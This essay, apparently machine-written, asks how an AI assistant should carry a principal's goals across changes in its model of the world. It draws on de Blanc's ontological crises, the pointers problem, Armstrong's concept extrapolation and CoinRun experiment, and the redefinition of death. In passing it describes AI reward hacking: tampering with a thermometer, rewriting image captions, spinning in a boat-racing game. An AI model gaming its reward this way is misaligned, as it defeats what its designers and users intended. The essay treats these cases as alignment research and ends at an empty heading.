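All this assumes that a word's purpose helps determine what it covers. Kripke and Putnam defended a different view for natural kinds, on which the word may already have covered or excluded the new case before anyone considered it. Putnam imagined a liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition. He argued that English speakers in 1750 couldn't have told the two apart, but their word "water" still referred only to H2O because that was what filled their rivers and wells. On the rival view, which fits Waismann's idea of open texture, some new cases remain unsettled until somebody decides them. Haslanger takes a similar position on race and gender, writing that "it is up to us to decide" what in the world they are.

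The assistant should look for different evidence under each of these views. If there is an underlying kind to discover, it should collect examples of what Viktor called letters and investigate what they have in common. Haslanger notes that the kind may be social, and that researchers could study citizens or democracies this way. Perhaps letters are private writings addressed to particular people. Emails would then be letters even if Viktor had always denied it, because he could be mistaken about them, just as people once wrongly thought whales were fish. A computer scientist could test whether the chatbot can reproduce his messages word for word, which would help show whether the "letters" survive inside it.

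If the new case needs a decision, the same technical facts still matter, but they only describe what is being decided. The assistant also needs evidence of Viktor's reasons, such as what he said when he wrote the note, whom he allowed to see his correspondence, and how he would have reacted to the imagined cases. His denial that emails are letters might show that he didn't mind who read his emails, and would no longer be a mistake for experts to correct.

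The two kinds of evidence can lead to different results. A bank statement with a covering note is a letter by most definitions, but Viktor probably didn't care who saw it. A voice message to his lover isn't a letter, but he might have cared about it more than anything in the box. For this sort of word, his reasons seem the better guide. That would change if he had left his sister "my gold", because a jeweller could tell which of his rings were gold. Even then, if he had always called a gilt watch "my gold watch" and promised it to her, the assistant should probably give it to her.

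Cappelen holds a more extreme version of the discovery view, on which meaning depends on how people introduced a word, how it passed from speaker to speaker, and much else that "we don't have" and never will. Thomasson objects that this makes meaning needlessly mysterious. There is also the practical objection that an assistant can't act on evidence nobody can obtain. This second objection doesn't apply to "gold" or "water", because laboratory tests can establish what those substances are.

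### Going back and forth between cases and principles

According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, we find out which kind a word tracks by looking at the world, and what "our concept" is by using reflective equilibrium. This method starts with judgements about particular cases and a general principle that might explain them. Where they conflict, we revise whichever is less convincing, until they fit together and new cases stop forcing changes. Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955 as a way of justifying rules of logic, and John Rawls later named it and applied it to justice.

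The assistant might begin with the principle that nobody should learn what Viktor wrote in private. This fits the note but fits badly with the newspaper interview. A better principle might be that nobody should make Viktor speak without his agreement. Spitale and Germani point out that someone could be content for relatives to read their diary after they die, but not for an AI to generate new statements from it.

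Then the assistant finds a video of Viktor's sixtieth birthday, in which he laughs as a friend does an impression of him. It could discount the video, since people laugh out of politeness at parties. Or it could revise the principle again, to forbid imitating Viktor only when he can't answer back. The new version explains both the birthday and the note, and it counts against the chatbot. The assistant can also test it, for example by checking how Viktor reacted when people imitated a friend who had died.

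When Rawls used the method, people were testing principles against their own judgements. Here the judgements should be Viktor's, but the assistant is guessing many of them. It could settle on a principle that fits its own guesses, while an assistant that began with the family in mind might settle on a different principle that fits its guesses equally well. What Viktor said and did should therefore count for more than any answer the assistant imagines he would have given, and a principle that explains only the imagined answers deserves little trust.

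### Several purposes, or none he could name

Suppose Viktor's daughter talks to the chatbot every evening and says it helps her. Spitale and Germani report that some early users of such systems have said the same, though there is little research, and critics fear that people will become dependent on these chatbots. Burning paper letters could protect Viktor's secrets and dignity while also serving his family. Deleting the chatbot would protect his secrets and dignity too, but it would hurt his daughter.

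Van de Poel argues that concepts with many functions are hard to revise because no single function can serve as the standard for a successful revision. The philosopher Jennifer Nado calls such concepts "multitaskers" and suggests replacing each with several narrower ones. The assistant can sometimes follow this advice, for instance by deleting everything confidential and giving the daughter the birthday cards her father sent her. But there is only one chatbot, and the assistant can't both keep and delete it.

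The note gives some evidence about which purpose mattered most to Viktor. If he had only wanted to spare his family's feelings, he could have let the assistant read the letters, burn the hurtful ones and pass on the rest. He ruled that out by adding "unread". This suggests that secrecy or dignity mattered more to him than his family's feelings, and either one counts against the chatbot in its present form. Without "unread", it might have been impossible to rank the purposes, and the method would have produced a list of considerations but no decision.

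The assistant could then fall back on what most people want. *Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave* reports a national US survey in which respondents broadly supported family-controlled memorials and educational uses but overwhelmingly rejected commercial and political uses, even by relatives. The paper proposes that courts presume permission for the uses people support and require explicit consent for the rest. That seems a sensible default for someone who left no instructions. The survey is weaker evidence about Viktor, because most people don't ask for their letters to be burned.

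Viktor might also have been unable to name a reason. Suppose the assistant once asked him why, and he said only that his father had done the same. Van de Poel observes that the meaning of widely used concepts is often tacit, and that attempts to put it into words may partly fail. Viktor might still have reacted firmly to the imagined cases, which would have revealed a purpose. If he had no firm reactions either, there may be no purpose for the assistant to find.

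Another possibility is that Viktor wanted a blunt rule. In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Queloz (2025) asks what reasons people have for using one concept over another, and argues that they sometimes need vague and even conflicting concepts. An instruction that gives no reasons can be similarly useful, because nobody can then decide that the reasons don't apply to a particular letter. If Viktor wanted such a rule, looking for his purpose could defeat it. The best evidence of why he wanted the letters burned is probably in the letters, and the assistant can't read them without disobeying him.

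In that case the assistant can preserve the plain effect of the instruction. Burning a box of letters left nothing for anyone to read, quote or learn from. Deleting the messages and the chatbot comes closest to that, and the assistant can do it without deciding what a letter is. Van de Poel thinks the designers of "brain death" succeeded in a similar way, by settling what doctors could do with certain patients and leaving the general concept of death alone.

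## Formal methods for carrying a goal into a new model of the world

Working out what purpose a word served takes judgement about a particular person's reasons. AI researchers have tried to do part of this work by calculation. They write a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every state in an agent's model of the world, and look for a rule that assigns numbers to the states of a new model. With a reliable rule, Ana's assistant could update its model of life and death without anyone asking again what she wanted.

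### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc (2011) made an early attempt in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In one example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms, so the old definition would no longer apply to anything. Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejected this because people care about the temperature itself, and an agent with a goal about readings could tamper with the thermometer.

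His procedure translates the goal instead:

1. Write the old and new models as finite lists of states. For each action, a table gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The actions and sensors are the same in both models.
2. Build a map φ from the new states to the old ones. Each new state gets a set of weights over the old states, and the weights add up to one. A second map goes from old to new, and need not exactly undo the first.
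3. Score the two maps. Take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back. Compare this with the new model's own prediction. Do the same starting from the old model, and compare the predicted sensor readings too.
4. Adjust both maps until the total mismatch is as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average value of the old states it maps to, using the weights.

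The last step is to compute U′(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) × U(s), where s′ is a new state, φ(s | s′) is the weight the map gives to the old state s, and the sum runs over all old states.

De Blanc measures mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical and grows as the translated prediction gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under the other model. If the other model gives an outcome probability 1 and the translated prediction gives it probability q, the penalty is ln(1/q). The score depends only on how the states behave, so their names don't affect it.

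His test case is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Standing at the right end is worth 1 and standing anywhere else is worth 0. The agent then learns that there are five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps, made small changes and kept those that improved the score. It found several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

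| New square | Old squares, with weights | Translated value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) and 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But the map between the models isn't perfect. In the new model, a step right from square 3 always leads to square 4. In the old model, the same agent is in square 2 or 3 with roughly equal probability, so the step takes it to square 3 or 4. Translating this result back gives the correct square a probability of only 0.36, a penalty of about 1.02, and gives square 5 a probability of nearly half. At the right-hand end, translating into the old model and back is exact, so there is no penalty. The example works well partly because the agent's goal is at a place where the two models match.

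De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It handles only models with a finite number of states, and the search takes too long when there are many.

### Choosing Ana's map

Suppose Ana has also told her assistant to keep her alive, and it values "alive" at 1 and "dead" at 0. Her body is failing, and she can have either an operation or a brain scan, but not both. The operation would give her an even chance of ordinary survival, so it is worth 0.5 regardless of how emulations are valued. The scan is certain to lead to a state that the old model lacks, in which her body is gone and an emulation of her is running.

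If the map sends the new state to "alive" with weight 0.7, the scan is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and the assistant chooses it. If the weight is 0.2, the scan is worth 0.2, and the assistant chooses the operation. Both calculations are correct, but people who disagreed about whether the emulation would be Ana now disagree about whether the weight should be above or below 0.5.

De Blanc's scoring rule is meant to set the weight without relying on anyone's opinion. This simplified example uses only the part of the rule that compares sensor readings, and it scores each sensor separately. In the old model, Ana answers messages and has a pulse when alive, and does neither when dead. The emulation answers messages but has no pulse. If the weight on "alive" is w, each message channel adds a penalty of ln(1/w), and each pulse monitor adds ln(1/(1 − w)). With *a* channels and *b* monitors, the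 total penalty is smallest when w = a/(a + b). The weight is therefore 0.7 for an assistant with seven channels and three monitors, and 0.2 for an assistant with one channel and four monitors.

Whether the assistant chooses the scan would then depend on how many devices Ana owned. Combining all the sensors into a single reading, as de Blanc does, is no better, because if an answer without a pulse is impossible under the old model, every weight gets an infinite penalty.

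*Extension & Universality* proposes another check on a change of model: the best decision in the old model should remain the best. For example, someone who predicts exam results by minimising squared errors can add a variable and keep the same aim. Both of Ana's maps pass this check. They keep "alive" at 1 and "dead" at 0, so they rank all the old options in the same order and differ only over the option that the old model didn't contain.

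The weight can also mean two things. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes an egoist who comes to believe that personal identity is a matter of degree, and who reasonably begins to care about people who are "partially them". For that person, 0.7 would measure how much of Ana survives, but for someone else it might be the probability that she survives at all. The formula gives the same result in both cases, but someone unsure whether Ana survives might want to wait for better evidence about emulations, while the egoist may have nothing left to find out.

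### Coarse goals and fixed categories

Averaging can make a goal less precise than the new model allows. Suppose an agent believes that it lives on a line with positions 0 to 9 and values each position at its own number. It then discovers that the line has 100 positions, ten for each old one. If the map sends new positions 70 to 79 to old position 7, each of them is worth 7. The agent then has no reason to move from 70 to 79, even though it was supposed to want to go as far along the line as possible. Signal engineers call this kind of loss aliasing.

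De Blanc's map is probabilistic, so its weights can change gradually. Position 75 might map half to 7 and half to 8, which would make it worth 7.5. Similarly, if the four old squares in the corridor had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new middle square would be worth about 1.5. This shows that smooth values are possible, but not that the scoring rule would produce them on a longer line.

A programmer could instead consider every utility function whose average over each group of new positions matches the old value, and pick the smoothest or simplest. But somebody has to supply the preference for smoothness, and it won't always be appropriate. Ana's instruction about her estate, for example, is meant to produce an abrupt change at her death.

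The crisis de Blanc describes may also never happen. If programmers write an agent's beliefs and goals in the same fixed categories, the agent has no way to abandon them. It will fit each new observation into the old categories, or become more and more confused when it can't. Its goal stays well defined but may no longer correspond to anything the programmers meant. An assistant whose only categories were "alive" and "dead" would classify the emulation as one or the other without signalling a problem, like the cat-and-dog classifier given a picture of an aeroplane.

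### The pointers problem

In de Blanc's examples, one agent changes its own model, but an assistant and its principal have different models from the start. John Wentworth describes the resulting difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People mostly value things they infer rather than directly observe, such as other people's happiness. Statisticians call these latent variables. People want the things themselves, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that others were happy. The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model.

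A person may want ghosts to be happy, even though ghosts don't exist. An AI that plans with the person's model of the world will make bad predictions, because that model is wrong. If the AI plans with a better model, the thing the person cares about may not appear in it.

Observing the person's choices doesn't solve this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks worlds lower when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice genocides that went unreported. The AI might conclude that people prefer genocides to be hidden. It also can't learn from someone's choices how much they value the happiness of strangers they can't affect.

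*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls the general difficulty underdetermination. It represents a person's values as a function from outcomes to numbers, where an outcome is a set of completely specified possible worlds. This is precise, but it assumes an answer to the question Ana's assistant is stuck on. "Ana is alive" would be a set of possible worlds, and somebody would have to decide whether it includes the worlds that contain only her emulation. Such problems arise even for apparently simple goals, and *Ontology identification* discusses the trouble a programmer might have writing a utility function for an AI that only has to make diamonds.

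Wentworth thinks there is hope for some cases. Trees are a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and examining one helps predict others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise what "tree" refers to. The same is probably true of "death" in ordinary cases. A method that found such patterns could also report an error when it found none, which would be much safer than returning a bad match.

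Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that when a model of the world changes, we keep the value and attach it to something in the new model. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* compares this to the old scientific rule of "saving the phenomena", under which a new theory must still account for familiar observations. Astronomers who put the sun at the centre of the solar system still had to explain why it appears to rise each morning. Similarly, someone who loves warmth and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles can keep loving it by attaching the feeling to that motion.

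In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong finds two successors to the idea of temperature, though the related idea of heat seems to have one obvious successor. The two for temperature are the physicist's quantity, which is the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and how hot and cold feel to people. An instruction to keep a bedroom "warm" could lead to different thermostat settings depending on which the assistant adopted.

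Some values have even more possible successors. Suppose a man leaves out food to keep the spirits of his ancestors happy, and then stops believing in spirits. He could give up the practice, or continue it because he enjoys it. He could decide that he had really wanted to honour his ancestors' memory, or keep some of the customs and drop any that now seem harmful. Comparing the two models can't determine which of these he would want. People have preferences about how to carry a value across, so an assistant should learn how its principal would want to handle such a loss. That requires evidence about the person, just as finding the purpose of Viktor's note did.

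*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) concludes that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer, although they couldn't ten years earlier. This seems largely right for ordinary requests, where language models may have made these formal methods obsolete. Programmers no longer have to define "diamond" in terms of atoms, because a model trained on human writing can usually tell what a person means by it. But a model that knows how people use "alive" still has to act on that knowledge, and people's use of the word doesn't settle whether it covers the emulation.

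### Concept extrapolation

De Blanc's method produces one translated goal, whereas Armstrong's approach, concept extrapolation, produces several candidates and looks for cases that tell them apart. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) illustrate the need for it with an AI police officer that has learned to treat a stopped heart as death, and so arrests heart transplant surgeons. They call this breakdown "model splintering" and want to extend the concept into the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

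On AXRP, Armstrong gives the example of an AI that gets a reward for images labelled "happy". In its training images, smiling people always have the word "happy" written across them, and the others have "sad". The AI then learns to change the writing. It could interpret its goal as smiles or captions, because every training image fits both.

A computer needs a way to select which candidate features to consider, because almost any detail could vary independently of the rest. Armstrong illustrates this with images of one handwritten digit above another, where two zeros count as "zero" and two ones count as "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could use hundreds, such as the upper left curve of one of the zeros. Showing it unlabelled images of a zero above a one narrows these down, because in those images the top and bottom digits differ. If the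 new images had mixed the left and right halves of digits, other features would have mattered.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to put this into practice, a method called DivDis that other researchers developed. DivDis trains a single network with several outputs. Every output has to classify the labelled old cases correctly, but the training penalises the outputs for giving related answers on unlabelled new cases, so their answers there differ as much as possible.

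Suppose Ana's assistant had learned "alive" from records in which a heartbeat, a living brain and a person's memories always went together. Unlabelled records of ventilator patients would separate the heartbeat from the other two. The emulation would separate the memories from the living brain. The assistant would then have three possible meanings of "alive" and two cases to ask Ana about. This is more useful than a single weight of 0.7 because it shows where the meanings differ.

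### The CoinRun experiment

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues tested their method, ACE, on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past monsters and lava to reach a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, so an agent would earn the same reward whether it learned to get the coin or to go right. The researchers trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place.

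ACE had the same kind of initial training. It then explored 50 of the new levels without reward information and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to "get the coin" and "go right". One version of the agent, which the researchers call prudent, pursued the average of the two. For another version, a person chose which of two pictures showed success. The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps on the new levels, using the chosen goal as its reward.

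| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent, with no human answer | 65.42% |
| ACE agent, after one human answer | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat the random one by only 3.63 percentage points, possibly just by avoiding monsters and lava. ACE's lead after the human answer was 16.20 points, though it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Some of this advantage may have come from practicing on the new kind of level, which the standard agent never did. Better evidence that ACE had learned a different goal comes from a level in which the standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while ACE turns back to collect the coin.

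Averaging the candidates worked fairly well here because the agent could try to achieve both. Averaging would be less useful to Ana's assistant once she is on the ventilator, because the two readings then require incompatible actions.

The researchers hoped that ACE could become a full solution, and expected later versions to choose between the candidates without a person's help. ACE is proprietary, which makes the result harder for others to check or build on. By August 2026 the work had led to a broader plan. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) proposes a research programme or company that would teach AI systems to extend human values to new situations, beginning with new benchmarks. Armstrong reports that ACE also passed a test in which all the photographs of tanks were darker than those of empty forest, so a classifier might learn to detect darkness instead of tanks.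 But he concedes that a well-trained image model could probably pass too, because its training data included so many tanks.

That concession points to the rival approach in *Broadening the training set for alignment*, which recommends training on a wider range of cases so that fewer situations are unlike anything the system has seen. Armstrong answers that this makes particular cases familiar without teaching a system what to do with unfamiliar ones. In practice, familiarity may often be enough. Nobody can supply real examples of emulations that inherited a bank account, but a language model's training text includes plenty of philosophy and fiction about them.

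### Concepts that a goal can't do without

Armstrong (2026) argues that extending values is harder than extending knowledge. Scientists kept and refined the concept of heat, but discarded vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special force. They lost nothing by discarding it, because their theories only had to predict what happens. An AI might likewise find that it predicts the world better in terms of atoms, and stop using the concept "human". But if its goal is to avoid human suffering, it can't just drop "human" or "suffering" from the goal, and has to replace them with some other concept or mixture of concepts.

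He adds that observation can't settle which one. With unlimited computing power and data, an AI could learn everything about how the world behaves by testing each model against it, but it would still have to choose what to value. An AI playing a boat-racing game could learn by exploring that spinning in circles scores the most points, but it would need more than exploration to recognise that the game's designers didn't want this. Likewise, the 0.7 and 0.2 maps are both consistent with everything that anyone could measure about the emulation.

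Armstrong also thinks that current language models can't generalise in this way and probably won't learn to. Readers of *Value generalisation 2*, where he argues this, raised several doubts. One said the story of the man and the plucked chicken was an unfair test, because a model given a few words of description has far less to go on than a person who can see the bird. Armstrong agreed that a system trained to describe scenes would solve that problem, but expected it to fail on others, as self-driving cars do in unusual traffic. He admitted that both sides can read the evidence as confirming their view.

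Language models also learn from human writing, so their values may cover about the same cases as people's values and become uncertain in the same places. If so, Ana's assistant would be unsure about the emulation because people are, and that might be the best anyone could expect.

Other readers asked what the research would involve and how anyone could check that it had worked. Armstrong declined to share all the details, but said that a good theory of generalisation would let researchers test, and to some extent prove, that an AI extends human values at least as well as any human would. This claim is hard to assess until someone publishes such a theory. It is also unclear what the proof would compare the AI with, since people disagree about emulations.

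The claim that a goal can never lose a concept has a further problem. The man who stopped believing in spirits may have been right to stop feeding them, but an assistant that always found something to take over the role of "spirits" would keep putting food out.

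## Death: how medicine and law reinterpreted the word

De Blanc's corridor and the CoinRun levels are small artificial worlds, but doctors and legislators had to reinterpret the word "death" while real patients were in hospital. Hospitals have used their answer for more than fifty years, though people still disagree about whether it is right and, if so, why.

Nair-Collins and Miller (2017) describe how brain death usually develops. An injury raises the pressure inside the skull, which makes it harder for blood to enter. Starved brain cells die and leak fluid, the brain swells, and the pressure rises further, until blood can no longer reach the brain. A destroyed brain no longer triggers breathing, so before the 1950s the heart ran out of oxygen within minutes. A ventilator moves air in and out of the lungs, and the heart generates its own beat as long as it has oxygen.

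### The Harvard committee and the Uniform Act

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed "irreversible coma" as a new criterion for death. *What Does the Public Need to Know About Brain Death?* (Busl, 2020) lists its tests. The patient had to be unresponsive, with no movement, breathing or reflexes, and a recording of the brain's electrical activity had to be flat. Doctors had to rule out other explanations and find no change at least 24 hours later.

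The committee gave two reasons for the change. Permanently unconscious patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and the old criterion could lead to controversy over obtaining organs for transplant. A surgeon had performed the first successful heart transplant only the year before, and at the time a doctor who removed a beating heart or switched off a ventilator risked breaking the law against homicide. Writers disagree about how much the need for organs influenced the committee. Busl thinks the committee was mainly concerned with defining death and the right to die. Loftus (2018), a critic of brain death, quotes an account of an earlier draft that mentioned a "great need for the tissues and organs of the hopelessly comatose". Harvard's medical dean objected to the wording, and the committee changed it.

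Neither reason was a discovery about dying. Someone could accept both and still wonder whether these patients were dead.

In 1980 the organisation now called the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for US states, produced the Uniform Determination of Death Act with the American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and a presidential commission on medical ethics (Bernat 2023, *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*). Under the act, a person is dead once either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" have irreversibly stopped. Doctors must determine this by accepted medical standards. Choi (2024), in *The conceptual injustice of the brain death standard*, counts 38 states that have adopted the brain criterion, and puts brain death at about 2% of US deaths. The older test of circulation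 and breathing still works for nearly all the others.

The presidential commission also supplied the argument that the Harvard committee had left out. It held that the brain integrates the organs into a single organism, and that without a brain, a ventilated body would be only a group of organs that machines keep going.

### Four readings

There are now four competing readings of "death", and some hospital patients are dead under one reading and alive under another. Some are brain-dead by all the usual tests but still have a working hypothalamus, a small brain region that helps regulate hormones and the body's salt. Others, in a vegetative state, breathe unaided and cycle between sleep and waking but show no awareness.

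| Reading | What a dead person has lost for good | Brain-dead, hypothalamus working | Vegetative, breathing unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | All functions of the brain | Alive, if "all" means all | Alive |
| Brainstem | Consciousness, brainstem reflexes and unaided breathing | Dead | Alive |
| Higher brain | The capacity for consciousness | Dead | Dead |
| Circulatory | Circulation and breathing | Alive | Alive |

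The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* discusses a thought experiment about decapitation that supports the whole-brain reading. Few people would think a person had survived if machines kept only the headless body going, but most would think so if surgeons kept the head conscious instead. Brain death resembles an internal decapitation because it cuts off the brain's blood supply. But the example might show only that consciousness matters, as supporters of the higher-brain reading believe. Defenders of the whole-brain reading need the commission's argument about integration to explain why all the brain's other functions matter too.

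British doctors adopted the brainstem reading in the 1970s. Its main advantage is that it matches what doctors test. Doctors around the world check for consciousness, brainstem reflexes and unaided breathing, but they don't check every function of the brain. Critics worry that an unusual injury could disable the tested brainstem functions while leaving some awareness that doctors can't detect. Defenders answer that a proper diagnosis starts with evidence of an injury that has also damaged the upper brain.

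The best argument for the higher-brain reading is that if people are essentially beings who can be conscious, someone who has permanently lost that capacity no longer exists, whatever their body is doing. In *An Alternative to Brain Death*, McMahan calls it a common mistake to assume that "death" has a single meaning and that people are simply organisms. However, no country has adopted the higher-brain reading, and nobody has a validated test for it. Choi cites research in which doctors rated up to 40% of patients with disorders of consciousness as less conscious than they were.

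The circulatory reading applies to people and other animals, and it carries the least risk that a living person will be declared dead. Its supporters say an organism dies when it can no longer keep its internal conditions stable and so resist decay. Deciding how long to wait after the last heartbeat is difficult. Surgeons who take organs from donors whose hearts have stopped usually wait five minutes. Doctors could restart some of those hearts but won't try, often because the patient refused resuscitation. "Irreversible" can therefore mean either that nobody can reverse the loss of circulation or only that nobody will.

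### Whether brain-dead patients are alive

Official US reports have said that the ventilator "masks" a death that has already happened. Nair-Collins and Miller argue that this gets the physiology wrong. If a doctor ventilated a corpse, its heart wouldn't start. The machine supplies only a flow of air, and the body has to do everything else. The lungs must keep making a substance that stops their air sacs from collapsing, because half of it is gone within five to ten hours. The bone marrow must make red blood cells, and the kidneys and glands must regulate the blood's chemistry. The ventilator is no more the sole cause of the heartbeat than the liver is.

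Some of these bodies also last a long time. Nair-Collins and Miller count at least 30 pregnant women whose bodies doctors supported for up to 107 days after brain death so that the foetus could develop. One boy's body survived for 20 years.

In 2008, a second presidential council accepted some of this evidence, acknowledging that brain-dead bodies can heal wounds, fight infection and maintain their temperature in an integrated way. It proposed a different account of life, on which a living organism senses what it needs and acts on its surroundings to get it. Breathing unaided meets this standard, but making red blood cells doesn't. Nair-Collins and Miller call the new account ad hoc, because the council's only apparent reason for abandoning the old one was that it counted brain-dead patients as alive. Defenders reply that biologists have a principled reason to care about interaction with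 the environment. *Complexity of defining death*, a published response, argues that an organism can die while some biological life continues in it.

The evidence seems strong against the claim that a machine alone keeps the body functioning. It is less decisive against the view that an organism is more than a set of cooperating organs, because measuring the organs can't settle that question.

Many doctors don't seem to rely on either official argument. Nair-Collins and Miller report surveys of Canadian intensive-care paediatricians, Canadian neurosurgeons and US neurologists. In each group, only a minority explained brain death in terms of a loss of integration or of the organism's vital work. Most said the patient would never be conscious again, or that further treatment was hopeless. Henry Beecher, who chaired the Harvard committee, wrote in 1970 of a "need to move death to the site of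 the individual's consciousness". Many doctors seem to accept the higher-brain reading but use stricter tests, which no vegetative patient would meet.

Winston Chiong suggested in 2005 that it was a mistake to look for a definition of death. Chiong thinks the word refers to a cluster of features, such as unconsciousness, the absence of breathing and heartbeat, and physical decay. Someone with all of them is certainly dead, but no shorter list is both necessary and sufficient. Some features matter more than others, and anyone who is still conscious is alive, whatever else they have lost. The boundary is therefore fuzzy, and society can choose among the readings that don't have absurd results. Chiong rejects the higher-brain reading because vegetative patients would count as dead, and the circulatory reading because a conscious person could in principle count as dead. That leaves the whole-brain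 reading, which is also convenient.

This fits the history well, since nobody had needed to rank the features before ventilators separated them. But supporters of the higher-brain reading don't find it absurd to call a vegetative patient dead, so Chiong's test for absurdity assumes part of what is in dispute.

Amir Halevy and Baruch Brody proposed drawing separate lines between life and death for organ donation, life insurance and the end of treatment. Critics object that families would have to hear that a relative was partly dead. Truog and Miller, in *Changing the Conversation About Brain Death*, avoid this problem by treating brain death as a legal status. On their view, a legally dead person may be biologically alive, just as a legally blind person may be able to see a little.

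### The attempt to revise the act

The Uniform Law Commission took up these arguments when it formed a committee to update the act. According to *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022), the committee had to decide, among other things, whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent" and what to do about patients whose hypothalamus still controls hormones.

The revision effort stalled in 2023, when its leaders emailed participants that they were pausing the work and would schedule no more drafting meetings, as Heartland Daily News reported. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, the committee's chair, vice chair and reporter, confirmed the pause in *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024). *The Enigma of Brain Death* attributes the pause to intractable disagreement, which arose once the commissioners learned that a body can live for years after the diagnosis. The Uniform Law Commission's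 *Drafting Committees* page still lists a Determination of Death Committee, but there is no sign that it has started drafting again, so the 1980 wording stands.

The old act probably lasted because people could agree on what doctors were allowed to do without agreeing on why. Revising it forced them to discuss the reasons.

### Jahi McMath and the New Jersey exemption

In December 2013, 13-year-old Jahi McMath bled heavily after throat surgery in Oakland, California, and her heart stopped. Two doctors found that she met the criteria for brain death, and the hospital told her parents that it would remove the ventilator. Her mother couldn't see how Jahi could be dead when her skin was warm and she sometimes moved. The hospital refused to fit a feeding tube, saying it would add to the "illusion that she is not dead".

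Jahi's family went to court and then moved her to New Jersey, where she was legally alive for years while still legally dead in California. According to HCPLive's *How Jahi McMath's Case Exposed the Limits of Brain Death* (2026), her body stayed on a ventilator for nearly five years and reportedly went through puberty. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan told HCPLive that isolated hormonal activity is not the organised brain function that a diagnosis of brain death is meant to rule out. Jahi developed liver failure, and in 2018 doctors declared her dead again, this time because her circulation and breathing had stopped.

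New Jersey is the only US state that lets people opt out of the brain criterion. Someone can record a religious objection in their medical notes, and doctors must then wait until the circulatory criterion is met before declaring death. HCPLive describes the exemption as covering moral objections too. Nobody in New Jersey can choose the higher-brain reading. Japan uses the circulatory criterion by default and the brain criterion for people who opt in to donate organs.

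Choi argues that every state should let people choose which criterion for death applies to them. Declaring someone dead lets a hospital free a bed and permits surgeons to take organs. For a family, it may mean giving up on a daughter or accepting that her soul has left. Choi thinks doctors wrong these families when they present a criterion that suits institutions as if it were a scientific finding, because this makes the families' resistance look ignorant. Under Choi's proposal, hospitals would ask patients in advance which criterion they accept. If a patient's views were unknown and nobody could speak for them, the hospital would use the circulatory criterion, because keeping a bed occupied for some days or weeks is a smaller mistake than withdrawing treatment from someone who would have considered themselves alive. Donors could also agree in advance to have their organs taken while they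 are unconscious, without anyone having to call them dead.

New Jersey gives some support to the proposal. Choi reports that its intensive-care units haven't overflowed and that its donation rates are similar to those of states of comparable size. But a single state with a religious exemption is limited evidence about a national system open to everyone. Critics point out that if each person chose a criterion, an attack that left two victims in the same condition could be murder in one case and assault in the other. Parents would also choose for children who have no view, as Jahi's did.

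Ventilators left doctors and relatives unsure how to describe a patient and how to treat one. Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, argues that philosophers often overstate how well a new concept can tell people what to do. On Halsband's account, "brain death" can help people decide how to treat a patient only if it engages with the moral considerations that made death important in the first place. Halsband uses reflective equilibrium to make that connection.

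Jahi's mother knew the term "brain death" and the law behind it, but neither gave her a reason to stop caring for a body that was still warm. The concept did give most doctors guidance again, since they could switch off a ventilator without fear of prosecution. Van de Poel's favourable verdict on the concept's designers seems right about hospitals, but Halsband's doubts apply better to families.

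### What people think the term means

Busl collects studies of what the public understands about brain death. In a survey of Ohio residents, over 98% had heard of it, but only a third thought that a brain-dead person was legally dead. More than half classed someone in a coma as dead. Even among relatives of patients whom doctors had declared brain-dead, only 28% could define the term correctly. The news media may be partly responsible. One analysis found misinformation in 72% of articles on the subject, and fewer than 4% explained what the term means medically.

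Both surveys are about twenty years old, and people may know more since the McMath case. But the results are still a reason not to assume that someone who writes "when I die" has the legal definition in mind. Some people mean a point later than legal death, and others, who think of a coma as death, mean an earlier one.

People's answers also depend on what they think should happen next. In experiments by Nair-Collins and Mary Gerend, members of the public read about an unconscious organ donor. They were more likely to say the donor was dead if their version presented the organ removal as morally good, although the donor's condition was the same in both versions. If Ana once remarked that a patient in a news story was "already dead", her assistant should check whether the story was about a transplant.

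### What "until I die" should mean

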